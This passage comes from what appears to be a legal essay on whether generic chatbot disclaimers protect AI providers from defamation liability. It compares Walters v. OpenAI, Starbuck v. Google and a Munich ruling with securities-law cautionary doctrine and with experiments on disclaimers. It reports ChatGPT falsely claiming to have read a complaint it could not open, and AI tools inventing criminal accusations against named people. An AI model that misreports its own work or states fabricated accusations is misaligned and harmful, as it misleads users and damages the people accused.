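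A provider that receives a complaint learns which claim is wrong, which a reader never learns from a footer. In the Munich case, Google's later overviews included something close to a specific caution, an express warning not to confuse the publishers' business with a "dubious" company that came up in similar contexts. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the old text would return.

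### What the judge left open in Starbuck v. Google

Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers that its AI tools gave between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and was involved in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck alleges that the AI invented them all, and Google did not contend that any were true. The judge denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

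Google argued that no reasonable person who received its disclaimers could rely on the answers, and that the disclaimers counted against any inference of actual malice. Both arguments had come up in *Walters*. Judge Adams did not decide whether either was right. Starbuck had not discussed a disclaimer in his complaint, and Google had not supplied one as an exhibit. Adams declined Google's request to take judicial notice of the wording, that is, to accept it without formal proof. The court could not tell what the disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it.

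These questions are sensible, but they are reasons to wait for evidence, and Adams expressly left the scope and effect of the disclaimers for later. Delaware's standard at this stage is also lenient, requiring only that the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the opinion doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer states facts.

Adams did reject one part of the *Walters* approach. Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement, so disbelief like Riehl's would not by itself defeat a claim there. Google argued that Tennessee law governed the case but did not claim that it differed from Delaware law on this point.

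Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A warning about honest mistakes would be a weak defense against such a claim, but the evidence for the claim is thin so far. Starbuck relies on AI output that supposedly admits the intent and also states that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on this output. Adams replied that the output might be accurate, which is enough to survive a motion to dismiss. It would count for little at trial, since a chatbot can invent a precise number of users as easily as it can invent a criminal record.

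Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department may be stronger evidence. He sent them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 answers. The court does not yet have their contents, but if they identified the same accusations, a general warning of errors would be a weak defence, because Google would have known which claims were false and could have tried to block them. Mark Walters could not show that OpenAI had this kind of knowledge.

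### Readers who have no reason to investigate

According to Starbuck, two people approached him in 2025 about answers they had received from Google's AI. A woman asked whether the assault allegations were true, and another person "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams said they had not immediately discounted the answers. Neither has been named, and Starbuck's lawyer conceded that identifying them could be a problem.

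If the account is accurate, the woman tried to verify the claim, which is what a disclaimer is meant to get users to do. But Starbuck's denial was weak evidence, since a guilty man would probably deny it too. Few people who look up a stranger have a source as good as the one Riehl called.

Riehl had good reason to check at length, as a journalist considering a story about a friend, but many readers do not. Someone deciding whether to buy a magazine from Verlagshaus24 would sensibly spend a minute or two checking and then shop elsewhere. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, customers allegedly cancelled contracts after reading an AI Overview. If that is true, a footer that made those customers less certain would not necessarily have kept their business, because an unresolved doubt about a contractor is a good enough reason to choose another.

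The Munich court's assumption about readers therefore seems closer to how people ordinarily search than the one in *Walters*. But the courts were deciding different questions on different records. The Georgia judge had evidence of what one reader saw and knew, while Adams had only Starbuck's allegations. The Munich judges were deciding whether Google should stop displaying certain statements. They could order that without finding Google at fault, so they did not need to consider warnings as evidence of reasonable care, which was one purpose the warnings served in *Walters*. German law also required Google to support the most damaging factual claims, and it has no equivalent of the American rule that public figures must prove actual malice. An American judge could therefore agree with the Munich court about how people read overviews and still rule for Google.

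### Warnings as a remedy in Italy

Italy's competition authority gave warnings more weight in its case involving the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where it treated clearer notices about hallucinations as a remedy. This is easier to defend in consumer protection than in defamation. A consumer authority wants users to know what kind of product they are relying on, and they can learn that from a prominent notice. But the doctor in Aachen needs his colleagues to disbelieve one particular story about him, and they could know that AI makes mistakes without suspecting that this story was one of them.

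## How securities law separates real caution from boilerplate

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem for decades in lawsuits by investors. Companies publish forecasts with warnings, some forecasts fail, and shareholders who lost money sue for fraud. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can defeat such a claim, but boilerplate, meaning standard text that would fit any company or product, ordinarily can't.

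### A forecast read beside its warnings

The leading case is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (available on Justia), which concerned bonds that financed the Trump Taj Mahal, a casino and hotel in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, which described the investment to buyers, the partnership behind the project said it believed it could repay principal and interest. Bondholders sued, claiming that this statement was misleading, and the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected their claim in 1993.

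The judges' reasoning depends on materiality. A misleading statement supports a fraud claim only if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. According to Mondaq's *The Bespeaks Caution Doctrine*, courts assume that anyone who received a prospectus read all of it, and they do not let investors rely on the optimistic parts alone. If the warnings directly address a forecast, the forecast may add nothing important to the "total mix" of information. A reasonable investor who read both would then not be misled, and a judge can dismiss the claim without a trial.

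The Taj Mahal prospectus warned investors about specific risks. It disclosed that the casino had no operating history and that nobody had experience running one that large in Atlantic City. It predicted that casino winnings per square foot would fall in 1990, partly because the Taj Mahal was opening. It also warned that if the partnership defaulted before construction ended, a foreclosure sale would not raise enough to repay the bonds. The sentence right after the disputed one cautioned that results might not meet expectations. The judges held that a blanket warning that investments carry risk would ordinarily be inadequate, and that cautions must be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections" in dispute. They found that the prospectus's warnings met this standard.

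The warnings did not change what the disputed sentence meant. The partnership still claimed to believe that it could repay the bonds, but investors now had reasons not to put much weight on that belief. Some courts reach the same result by holding that an investor who saw the warnings could not reasonably have relied on the forecast. Both approaches concern how much a reader would rely on a claim after understanding it. The judge in *Walters* went further and used warnings to decide whether the answer stated facts at all.

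The bondholders complained that the prospectus never disclosed that the casino would have to win an average of $1.3 million a day to pay its debts. The Third Circuit called this figure superfluous because a reasonable investor would already understand that the casino needed a particularly high daily win. That was generous, since $1.3 million is much more useful than "particularly high" to someone deciding whether to lend. The same opinion quotes the Supreme Court's warning that a misleading statement stays misleading if only a financial analyst could spot its conflict with the rest of the document.

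The size of the risk mattered more in a recent ruling, *Wong v. Hesai Group*, which the law firm Katten describes in a June 2026 survey. A maker of vehicle sensors had warned investors that a shift towards cheaper products would reduce its profit margins. The court let the claim proceed anyway, because the company had not disclosed how large the gap in margins was. The rulings are compatible, since the gap was an existing fact and the daily target was not. Still, readers can't tell whether to worry about a risk if they know only its direction, and "AI can make mistakes" also leaves out the size.

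### The statutory safe harbor

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once generally kept forecasts out of company filings. It later encouraged them, and in 1979 it adopted rules to protect forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Horwich (2010), in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, explains why these rules achieved little. A judge could not decide whether a company had acted in good faith without examining the facts, so even an honest company faced a long and expensive case.

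In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA), which created a "safe harbor", or protection from liability for anyone who meets its conditions. A company can qualify in any one of three ways under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*.

| Route | What protects the forecast | What the court examines |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The company identifies it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make results differ materially | The wording |
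| Immateriality | The forecast would not matter to a reasonable investor | The importance of the forecast |
| No actual knowledge | The investors fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false or misleading | The speaker's state of mind |

The knowledge route can protect a forecast that carries no warning. Investors suing over a company's forecast have to prove that an executive officer made or approved it knowing it was false or misleading, and proof of recklessness is not enough.

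Instead of listing every risk, a company executive who makes a forecast aloud can say that the statement is a forecast, that results might differ materially, and that a particular, readily available document explains why. That document must contain meaningful, specific cautions.

The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits and excludes several kinds of statements, including those made in initial public offerings or about the operations of partnerships. It probably would not have covered the Taj Mahal forecast, which was about a partnership's operations. Courts still apply the older doctrine to forecasts that the statute excludes.

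### Where a warning stops working

Warnings do not excuse errors about the present or the past. *Judicial Interpretations*, a chapter in a law book, states that cautionary language cannot protect misleading statements of fact. This makes sense because a company has last year's sales in its own records, and if it reports them wrongly, a general warning about error doesn't help investors find the right number. By contrast, nobody knows next year's sales, so a company that warns about them is disclosing a real uncertainty.

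Fact and forecast are harder to separate in practice. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a drug company announced that the challenges of a bad period were "now behind us", and then lost $179 million in one quarter. Investors argued that the statement was about the present. According to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* (1999), the appeals court treated it as forward-looking because only later events could verify it. The court also protected a list that mixed existing problems with predictions, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop publishing useful information.

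A warning can also mislead by presenting an existing problem as a possibility. Peloton, the exercise-bike company, warned that it might end up with excess inventory and have to sell at a discount. Investors alleged that both things had already happened, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that they could sue over the warning. In February 2026 another appeals court reached a similar result about the toy company Funko. Its judges reasoned that a warning about what could go wrong implies that it hasn't gone wrong yet, and so is partly a statement about the present. Katten also quotes an earlier decision that took the opposite view, that risk warnings are "inherently prospective" and are not meant to inform investors about current harms. The newer rulings seem closer to ordinary usage, since a driver told that a bridge may be out would be misled if the speaker had just watched it collapse.

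*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows that a warning can address the right subject and still be inadequate. In May 2001, American Express reported a quarterly loss of $182 million on risky bonds and predicted that losses for the rest of the year would be "substantially lower". Several pages later, it warned that deterioration in the market for such bonds could cause further losses. In July, it announced another $826 million in losses. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2010), the appeals court found the warning vague and close to boilerplate. It amounted to saying that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had also used the same language in filings that predated its latest information about the bonds, which undercut any claim that it had tailored the warning to the forecast.

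American Express still won, because the safe harbor also protects forecasts unless the people making them actually knew they were false, and the investors had not alleged enough to show that its managers did. The judges called the case close because management knew that further deterioration was likely and had no reasonable basis for estimating its size.

### Which risks a company has to name

Even a detailed warning may list the wrong risks. Baxter International, a maker of medical products, predicted that its 2002 revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens". When disappointing results came out that July, its shares fell from $43 to $32. Baxter had warned about interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and currency movements, among other risks. Investors argued that the warnings omitted problems Baxter already had, such as the closure of its low-cost plants and a sterility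 failure that destroyed more than $10 million of product.

Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, wrote for the appeals court that the requirement of meaningful cautionary statements "is not itself meaningful". If a company had identified every factor that could spoil its forecast, nobody could call the forecast misleading, and the company would not need a safe harbor. But if any omission defeats the protection, the safe harbor never works. He concluded that a company need not predict what will actually go wrong, but must disclose the principal risks it faces when it makes the forecast. Saying "All businesses are risky" is not enough. Neither is listing business lines and noting that any of them might have problems, since a company could publish that "even if a precipice was in sight".

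Easterbrook could not tell whether Baxter's list met this standard without evidence about the risks at the time. He noted that the wording had stayed the same while the risks changed, and he sent the case back for investigation. This was a drawback, because Congress had wanted judges to end weak cases before that stage. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had asked the Supreme Court to intervene, complained in *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005) that the decision "eviscerates" the safe harbor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paul Weiss reported in 2007 that the feared demise of the safe harbor had not happened.

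Baxter's executives often spoke without mentioning the written warnings, and the investors who sued did not claim to have heard them or read the press releases. Instead, the investors argued that professional traders had taken the forecasts into account and pushed up the share price. Easterbrook answered that traders must have taken the published warnings into account too, so the price reflected both. In such a market, a warning can protect people who never see it. Chatbot answers have no comparable market, so a user who misses the warning can't rely on professionals to have taken it into account.

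### A speaker who knows the forecast is false

On a plain reading of the statute, Baxter's managers would be protected if they had listed the important risks, even if they privately knew that the forecast was hopeless. The statute joins the caution route and the knowledge route with "or", and only the knowledge route mentions what the speaker knew. Horwich defends this reading based on the text and the legislative history, but concedes that there may be policy reasons for a different rule. Under the official report on the bill, courts should not examine the speaker's state of mind when they assess the warnings. The older rules had failed because they required that inquiry, so reading it into the word "meaningful" would undo much of what Congress was trying to achieve.

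*Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (Brinker, 2012) rejects the majority view, which it summarizes as "if there is caution, there is never fraud." Brinker would count a caution as meaningful only if it is specific to the company and the forecast and reasonably reveals anything the company knows that makes the forecast false. *A Cautionary Look at a Cautionary Doctrine* (Fine, 2016) reports a similar dispute over the judge-made doctrine, with appeals courts disagreeing about whether a company must believe its own forecast. Fine argues that it should have to.

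The *Slayton* judges called a related question "thorny", noting that a court can hardly decide which risks were important at the time of a company's statement without considering what the company knew. They asked the SEC for its views and suggested that Congress give further direction, but they did not decide the question because the warning was too vague in any case.

Horwich interprets the statute better, but Brinker better explains how a warning works. A list of risks normally suggests that the speaker has weighed them and still expects the forecast to come true. If the speaker expects it to fail, an investor could read every risk on the list without learning that fact, which would have changed the investor's decision.

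### Warnings about the speaker

Langevoort (1994), in *Disclosures that "Bespeak Caution"*, noted that many courts had recently embraced the bespeaks caution doctrine. One worry is that courts will accept boilerplate as a defense, because a judge can more easily see that a warning exists than tell whether it would have informed anyone. The best reply is that the doctrine, properly applied, already forbids this. *Trump Casino* requires tailored warnings, and in *Slayton* a court enforced that requirement against a large company. Courts can also be too strict. Easterbrook pointed out that companies facing heavy liability for forecasts would stop making them, leaving prediction to outsiders who know less.

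The law professor Franklin Gevurtz makes a more basic objection in *Rethinking Cautions Accompanying Investment Predictions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Investors listen to a manager's forecast because they expect an honest, expert judgment. What Gevurtz calls credibility cautions give them reasons to doubt that they are getting one, such as an admission that the manager never investigated the matter. Contingency cautions merely list events that could upset the forecast, such as a recession or a new competitor. He studied court opinions and found that companies almost always supply contingency cautions, which give investors little new information and appear beside sincere and insincere forecasts alike. In his view, they help fraud because they draw attention to outside events and away from the person making the forecast.

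Gevurtz finds support in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court's decision on when a statement of opinion misleads investors. An opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it. It can also mislead if the speaker sincerely holds it but doesn't disclose that they investigated less than a reasonable investor would expect or ignored contrary facts. If a company writes "we believe our contracts are lawful", readers will normally assume that someone competent has looked at the contracts. The reasoning resembles *Milkovich*, the defamation case in which "in my opinion" did not remove the implication that the speaker knew damaging facts. Gevurtz concludes that cautions should count only if they correct what an opinion implies about its basis. He acknowledges that courts have not yet drawn this conclusion from *Omnicare*.

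Gevurtz's account of what misleads people is persuasive, but his proposed rule has problems. The two kinds of caution overlap. When the Taj Mahal prospectus disclosed that nobody had run a casino that large in Atlantic City, it described a business risk and also gave a reason to doubt the partnership's expertise. And if companies must disclose every fact that might cast doubt on their sincerity, investors will search for an omitted fact after each failed forecast, and judges will again be examining states of mind. Gevurtz answers that candid disclosure would let investors judge the speaker's credibility in advance, so a jury would not have to do it later. This might work for a fact as definite as a missing investigation, but it is harder to see how a company could list every reason to doubt itself.

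All these rules assume a calm investor who reads everything and weighs it sensibly. Huang (2005) disputes this in *Moody Investing and the Supreme Court*, arguing that courts should also consider how cautionary language affects investors' moods. An experiment described by freewritings.law (2018) suggests that disclaimers can also leave investors feeling less wronged after a loss.

### The answer about Mark Walters under the same test

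These rules apply to *Walters* only by analogy, because Walters brought a defamation claim under Georgia law, and neither the bespeaks caution doctrine nor the PSLRA governs such claims. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, adopted the *Trump Casino* version of the doctrine in *Saltzberg v. TM Sterling/Austin Associates, Ltd* (1995), but that was a securities case.

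The analogy fails at the first step for OpenAI because ChatGPT's answer described a lawsuit that already existed and accused Walters of embezzlement that had supposedly already happened, so it was not a forecast. Language models generate text by predicting likely words, but that doesn't make the answer a forecast either, since the *Ivax* court looked at what would verify the claim. Anyone with the complaint could have checked ChatGPT's claim the same day.

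A defender of the ruling could still argue that the reason for excluding facts applies weakly here. A company can look up last year's sales, but ChatGPT could not open the complaint and OpenAI could not review each answer. Riehl, the journalist who asked the question, was better placed to check the answer than either. This argument is fair for this exchange, so the rest of the test is worth applying.

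OpenAI's general warnings would do badly by the standards of securities law. The line below the text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", which covers nearly everything a user might ask about. It resembles the list of business lines that Easterbrook considered inadequate. It also stayed the same whether an answer was accurate or invented, much as Baxter's warnings stayed the same when its plants closed. A short notice could in principle rely on a longer document, as an executive's spoken forecast can, but OpenAI's Terms of Use only repeated the general warning and advised users to check the answers.

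By contrast, the notice that ChatGPT could not open the link was specific and timely. It was also what Gevurtz calls a credibility caution, because it disclosed that the system had no basis for describing the complaint. It stated the limitation as a present fact, whereas "ChatGPT may be unable to open some links" would have had the same fault as Peloton's warning. Securities law would support the judge in giving this notice substantial weight.

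Securities law would not support the judge's decision to count ChatGPT's inconsistent later claims to have read the document as a further reason for suspicion. Under *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead even through what it implies about the speaker's investigation, and ChatGPT expressly claimed an investigation that never took place. A securities court would more likely hold that the false claim cancelled the notice than that it reinforced it. OpenAI's best answer would be that the real complaint made the conflict obvious to Riehl without a specialist's help.

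The notice about the knowledge cutoff was also specific, but it came after the accusation, and the statute requires cautions to accompany the statement. It still came before Riehl decided whether to publish. An investor who receives a correction before buying has little to complain about, so the notice is relevant to whether Riehl relied on the answer. His experience of invented answers would not help OpenAI show that its wording was adequate, because a court applying the securities test would consider a reasonable investor without that experience.

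The two areas of law also protect different people. An investor who reads that a casino has no operating history can refuse to buy its bonds, so it seems fair to hold that investor to the warning. Walters, like Reyes in the earlier example, was not the reader and had no decision to make.

The holding on fault is the part of *Walters* that fits securities law best. The judge found no evidence that OpenAI knew the answer was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under the securities safe harbor, a forecast made without actual knowledge that it was false is protected, however poor its warnings. American Express won on that basis after the court had dismissed its warning as close to boilerplate. The Georgia judge could likewise have given the footer and the Terms of Use little weight and still ruled for OpenAI, without deciding that a flat accusation of embezzlement was not a statement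 of fact.

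## What investors and consumers do with required caveats

Securities law assumes that investors who read the warnings beside a forecast will give the forecast less weight. Asay and Hales (2018) tested this assumption in *Disclaiming the Future*, using two experiments with nonprofessional investors recruited through an online marketplace for research participants. The first experiment examined how a disclaimer affects people's estimate of a company's worth, and the second examined how people feel about the company after losing money.

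### A forecast from a beverage company

CPA Practice Advisor's *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers* (2018) describes the first experiment. The 241 participants read about 100 words on a fictional beverage company and rated the value of its shares from 0 to 100. They then read a press release in which the company reported disappointing quarterly earnings but gave reasons to expect improvement. Half of them read a version with a 120-word disclaimer that warned against placing "undue reliance" on the projections.

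Participants next rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the information in the release was reliable. The average was 5.36 without the disclaimer and 4.86 with it, a statistically significant difference. IR Impact's *Legal disclaimers make inaccurate company statements more palatable to investors, finds study* (2018) also reports that people who saw the disclaimer were less enthusiastic about the company's future results. But when participants valued the shares again, the two groups lowered their estimates by about the same amount. A release that included the optimistic statements led to markedly higher valuations than one that left them out, and the disclaimer did little to offset this.

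The result is less damning than it sounds. Participants who saw the disclaimer still rated the release as somewhat reliable on average, and a half-point drop in that rating might lower valuations by too little for a study of this size to detect. Asay and Hales claim only "little evidence" of an effect. The reliability question also covered the whole release, including the reported earnings, so it only roughly measured trust in the forecast.

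Participants may even have been sensible to leave the valuation alone if the disclaimer was generic enough to accompany any company's forecast. The lower reliability rating would then be the odd result. Perhaps participants were partly repeating what they had just read in the disclaimer.

### Blame after a loss

In the second experiment, Asay and Hales gave 200 participants the same materials, and half again saw the disclaimer. Everyone had to imagine that the release had persuaded them to invest more, that the promised improvement never came, and that they had lost a substantial sum. Half then learned that the managers had apparently known their optimistic statements were false or misleading, while the other half learned that the managers had believed them.

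According to CPA Practice Advisor, participants felt only mildly entitled to compensation when the managers had been sincere, whether or not they had seen the disclaimer. When the managers had knowingly misled them, average entitlement was 4.35 out of 7 without the disclaimer and 3.86 with it, so the disclaimer made people more forgiving of dishonest managers. Free Writings, a legal blog, reports nearly the opposite. It says the disclaimer helped mainly honest companies and may have increased demands for compensation from dishonest ones. CPA Practice Advisor's account is more credible because it gives the averages.

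Few other studies bear so directly on whether a caveat can shift blame without changing readers' judgment. The same 120-word disclaimer barely changed investors' valuations, but it made them think they had a weaker claim after a loss. Asay and Hales conclude that investors behaved after the loss as if the disclaimer had protected them before it. If that happens outside the laboratory, a company benefits from a warning that did little for its investors. This would also help explain why a firm might keep a footer that it knows users ignore.

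However, that conclusion combines two separate experiments. In the second, participants did not decide how much to invest. The researchers told them that the release had persuaded them, so those who had seen the disclaimer had to imagine disregarding a warning and may have blamed themselves for it. Real investors who never noticed the disclaimer might not blame themselves. The losses were also imaginary. The half-point difference in indignation might disappear when people lose actual savings, or it might grow once the company's lawyers cite the disclaimer.

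Asay and Hales also tested only one style of disclaimer. They suggest that a caution might work better in plain English, with less boilerplate, or attached to the particular forecast it qualifies. *The Effect of a Cautionary Notice on Investors' Reactions*, a conference paper, reports an experiment that gives some support for this. It tested a notice pointing out that managers choose how to word their disclosures. Investors who saw the notice placed a lower value on companies whose good news was easy to read. The notice gave them a reason to doubt the smooth wording, much like the warnings about the speaker that Gevurtz recommends in securities law.

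The disclaimer did not remove all blame. When both kinds of managers used it, participants still felt more wronged by those who knew the truth than by sincere ones. Most courts read the securities safe harbor more leniently, holding that adequate warnings can protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false. Asay and Hales see their results as support for courts that have narrowed this protection. That seems a fair comment on the majority reading, although a court might also have found the study's disclaimer too general to protect anyone.

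A chatbot user who loses money by following a wrong answer is in much the same position as these investors, having both read the caveat and suffered the harm. Anna Reyes, the charity treasurer in the earlier example, never saw the footer, so it gives her no reason to feel less wronged. But it might make the board members who dismissed her less angry with the AI company once they learned the truth. She could then lose the support of the people best placed to complain on her behalf.

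### When the price already reflects the warning

Defenders of securities disclaimers can cite Judge Easterbrook's argument in *Baxter* that the market price already reflects the warnings, so amateur valuations hardly matter. Suppose a share is worth $50 to someone who discounts a rosy forecast and $60 to someone who believes it. If professional traders keep the price at $50, the believer pays $50 too and loses nothing on the purchase by skipping the warning. This is a good objection to treating the first experiment as evidence of harm, because 241 people's valuations of an invented company are weak evidence about the price of a heavily traded one.

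Even in such a market, the protection is incomplete. The believer may put too much of their savings into one company because $50 looks like a bargain. Professionals can account only for the information in a warning, and boilerplate contains almost none. The objection also does not apply to the second experiment, because a fair price does not restore blame that a disclaimer has removed.

The argument applies poorly to AI answers because it depends on many people examining the same claim and paying the same price. When a board member privately asks a chatbot about Reyes, nobody else sees the answer, so an expert who would have spotted the mistake can't bet against it. The board member alone decides how much weight to give the accusation, and Reyes is harmed if they believe it.

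Competition between chatbots is a weak substitute. Reviewers test them and customers may leave those that make too many errors, which gives companies a reason to improve average accuracy. This might reduce the number of false accusations, but it doesn't help the board member judge the one on the screen. Search summaries are a partial exception, since many people may see the same claim and its subject may find it and complain, as the publishers in the Munich case did. But the subject may already have lost customers by then.

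### No guarantee of future results

Prices do not protect everyone, even in finance. A mutual fund, which pools investors' money, generally sells its shares at the value of the assets it holds, so skeptical professionals do not make an overrated fund any cheaper. According to *Worthless Warnings* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), investors flock to funds with high past returns, although these have little if any relationship to future returns. Managers earn fees on the amount invested, so fund companies have good reason to advertise their past top performers. US regulators require these advertisements to warn that past returns do not guarantee future ones.

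Mercer and her co-authors compared this required warning with a stronger one and judged the required one ineffective. The stronger one stated that funds that have beaten their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future". Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010) reports that it worked better but still did not completely dissuade the students in the experiment. The researchers conceded that the students probably read more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine, so both warnings would probably have less effect in ordinary life.

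The wording probably matters a great deal. "Does not guarantee" would be true even if nine out of ten winning funds kept winning, so a reader who expects a good fund to stay good can accept the warning and invest anyway. The stronger warning contradicts that expectation. "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness as the required warning.

A later study, USC Marshall School of Business' *No Guarantee* (2021), similarly reports that the required warning failed to counter the biases these advertisements exploit. It notes that earlier research had found past performance "irrelevant", which is much stronger than saying it guarantees nothing. British researchers have proposed a warning that compares readers with other investors and directs them towards funds with lower fees, as one of the researchers, Newall, explains in Leeds University Business School's *'Past performance' disclaimer does not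 lead to good investment decisions*. A chatbot could similarly direct someone who asks about a criminal charge to the court's records.

### "Results not typical"

People who buy diet programs have no market price to protect them either, because a program costs the same whether or not they believe its advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. From 1980, its guidelines allowed a company to use testimonials from unusually successful customers if it clearly disclosed that other people might not do as well. Many advertisements used the words "results not typical", and the FTC commissioned two studies of how people understood such advertisements.

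Hastak and Mazis (2003) interviewed 200 dietary supplement users in shopping malls for *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*. Most of them read a booklet with 18 testimonials about a supplement's benefits for breathing, energy and pain. Some versions had a boxed caveat on every page, and the bluntest caveat began, "These testimonials do not prove our product works."

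None of the four caveats that Hastak and Mazis tested significantly reduced the share of readers who thought the supplement would help at least half of the people who tried it. Depending on the complaint, that share was 71 to 79 percent with no caveat and 68 to 74 percent with the blunt caveat.

Many readers had apparently paid little attention to the caveats. When interviewers asked what the booklet communicated, only one of the 132 people who had seen a caveat mentioned it. When they asked directly about a disclaimer, 27 to 48 percent correctly recalled its message, depending on the version. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because the longest caveat had the highest recall and 97 percent of that group still thought the supplement would raise energy in at least half of its users. The groups had only about 35 people each, most of them aged 60 or over, and 18 enthusiastic testimonials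 are hard for one notice to counteract.

The second study was larger and measured what people took the advertisement to claim separately from what they believed. Hastak and Mazis (2004), in *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity Advertisements*, used 1,624 interviews, 582 of them about a fictional diet program called WeightGuard. The people in this group had all tried to lose weight in the past year and had used a weight-loss product or program. In one version of the advertisement, five customers claimed to have lost between 48 and 72 pounds. Caveats, when included, were in bold red type. Interviewers took the advertisement away, asked what it had suggested about new users, and then asked for the person's own opinion.

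| Caveat on the advertisement | Thought it suggested new users could lose at least 48 pounds | Thought it suggested this for at least half of new users | Personally expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 36% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 55% | 28% | 83% |
| "You are not likely to have similar results" | 48% | 23% | 81% |
| Average user loses about 10 pounds | 15% | 3% | 42% |

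The two vaguer caveats significantly reduced the share of people who thought the advertisement promised a loss of at least 48 pounds, although about half still thought so. As with the beverage company's disclaimer, people partly took in the warning, but it did not significantly change what they personally expected. The caveat that gave the average result changed both their reading of the advertisement and their own expectations.

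Hastak and Mazis point out that many people who saw the ten-pound figure still expected a much larger loss. The testimonials may not be the cause, since 50 percent of people who saw an advertisement with no figures and no caveat also expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds. The ten-pound figure seems to have cancelled most of the testimonials' effect without changing people's existing optimism about diet programs.

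The results were less consistent when the customers claimed losses of 24 to 36 pounds. Of people who saw no caveat, 58 percent thought new users could lose at least 24 pounds, compared with 75 percent of those who saw "results not typical" and 38 percent of those who saw the ten-pound average. The increase with "results not typical" may be due to chance, since each group had only about 65 people, but it is no evidence that the vague caveat works.

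"Results not typical" also had erratic effects on opinions about the other products. In one advertisement for a vending-machine business, it reduced the share of people who expected new owners to earn at least $1,200 a month from 52 to 29 percent. In one for a cholesterol supplement, the share who expected a drop of at least 30 points rose from 38 to 71 percent with the caveat. In most comparisons, the caveat made no significant difference.

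### How the tests changed the rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had doubted these caveats from the start. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008), a proposal for revising the guidelines, recounts that in 1975 the agency wanted advertisers with unusual testimonials to disclose the typical result. In 1980 it still thought a disclaimer alone would probably not be enough, but it would not say this was always so. It therefore let advertisers either give the typical result or say that the featured result was unusual. Most of the argument over the revision was about whether to keep that choice.

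The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) removed it in the final *Guides* (2009). Since December 2009, an advertiser that cannot show that a testimonial is representative has had to disclose what customers can generally expect, with evidence to support the figure. In a footnote explaining the new rule, the FTC cites its tests of "results not typical" and the stronger caveat. The FTC revised the guidelines again in 2023, and the law firm Proskauer notes that the agency still considers such phrases insufficient.

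Experiments could change this rule because the FTC asks what message reasonable consumers take from an advertisement. The judge in *Walters* also asked about a reasonable reader, but she relied largely on one user's history to answer. The FTC also did not require that most people be misled. Its 2008 proposal said a "substantial number" of people took the testimonials to be representative despite the caveats, although the figure in one group was only 23 percent. By that standard, a footer would fail if a quarter of readers still took a false accusation as a statement of fact.

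Advertisers argued that many people who understood a testimonial as typical did not believe it, and so were not deceived. The data partly support them. Among people who saw the 48-to-72-pound advertisement without a caveat, 75 percent thought it suggested a loss of at least 40 pounds, but only 39 percent personally expected an average loss that large. The FTC answered that an advertisement is deceptive because of the claim people take from it. Its own figures supported a better answer, which is that people can discount an exaggerated claim and still believe far too much. The testimonials had raised the share who expected a loss of at least 20 pounds from 50 to 87 percent.

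Other objections were weaker. One group of advertisers proposed larger disclaimers, but those in the tests were already more prominent than usual. Another submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their results to differ from those in a testimonial. The FTC replied that some questions were leading and that the people surveyed had not looked at any advertisement. Even so, 31 percent of those asked about weight-loss programs expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial. A more reasonable objection was that two studies of printed advertisements were limited evidence for a rule covering every medium.

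The new rule still allows for some context. The guidelines are advisory, and in a case against an advertiser the FTC has to prove that the particular advertisement was deceptive. The agency accepts that a casino can show someone winning $100,000 on a slot machine, because people already know that most gamblers don't win that much. An AI company could argue that people know just as well that chatbots make mistakes, but this doesn't tell them which of a chatbot's claims to discount, while people who see the casino ad know to discount the jackpot.

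Taha (2021), a law professor who co-wrote the mutual fund study, thinks that even disclosing the typical result cannot stop these advertisements from deceiving people, and that regulators should seriously consider banning them. The FTC's tests support him only in part. After seeing the ten-pound average, 3 percent of people thought the more extreme advertisement promised that half of new users would lose at least 48 pounds. For the milder one, 26 percent thought half would lose at least 24 pounds. Disclosure worked better against the more extreme claim, so the case for a ban may be strongest for testimonials that are only moderately misleading.

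The closest equivalent to the ten-pound average for a chatbot would be a measured error rate for the kind of question being asked. A provider could test a sample of answers that accuse named people of crimes and report how many were false, without having to check every answer before a user saw it. An error rate of, say, 40 percent would not show whether the charge against Reyes was true, but it would give a board member a much better reason to call the court than the warning "AI can make mistakes" does.

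## What "AI can make mistakes" does to trust and reliance

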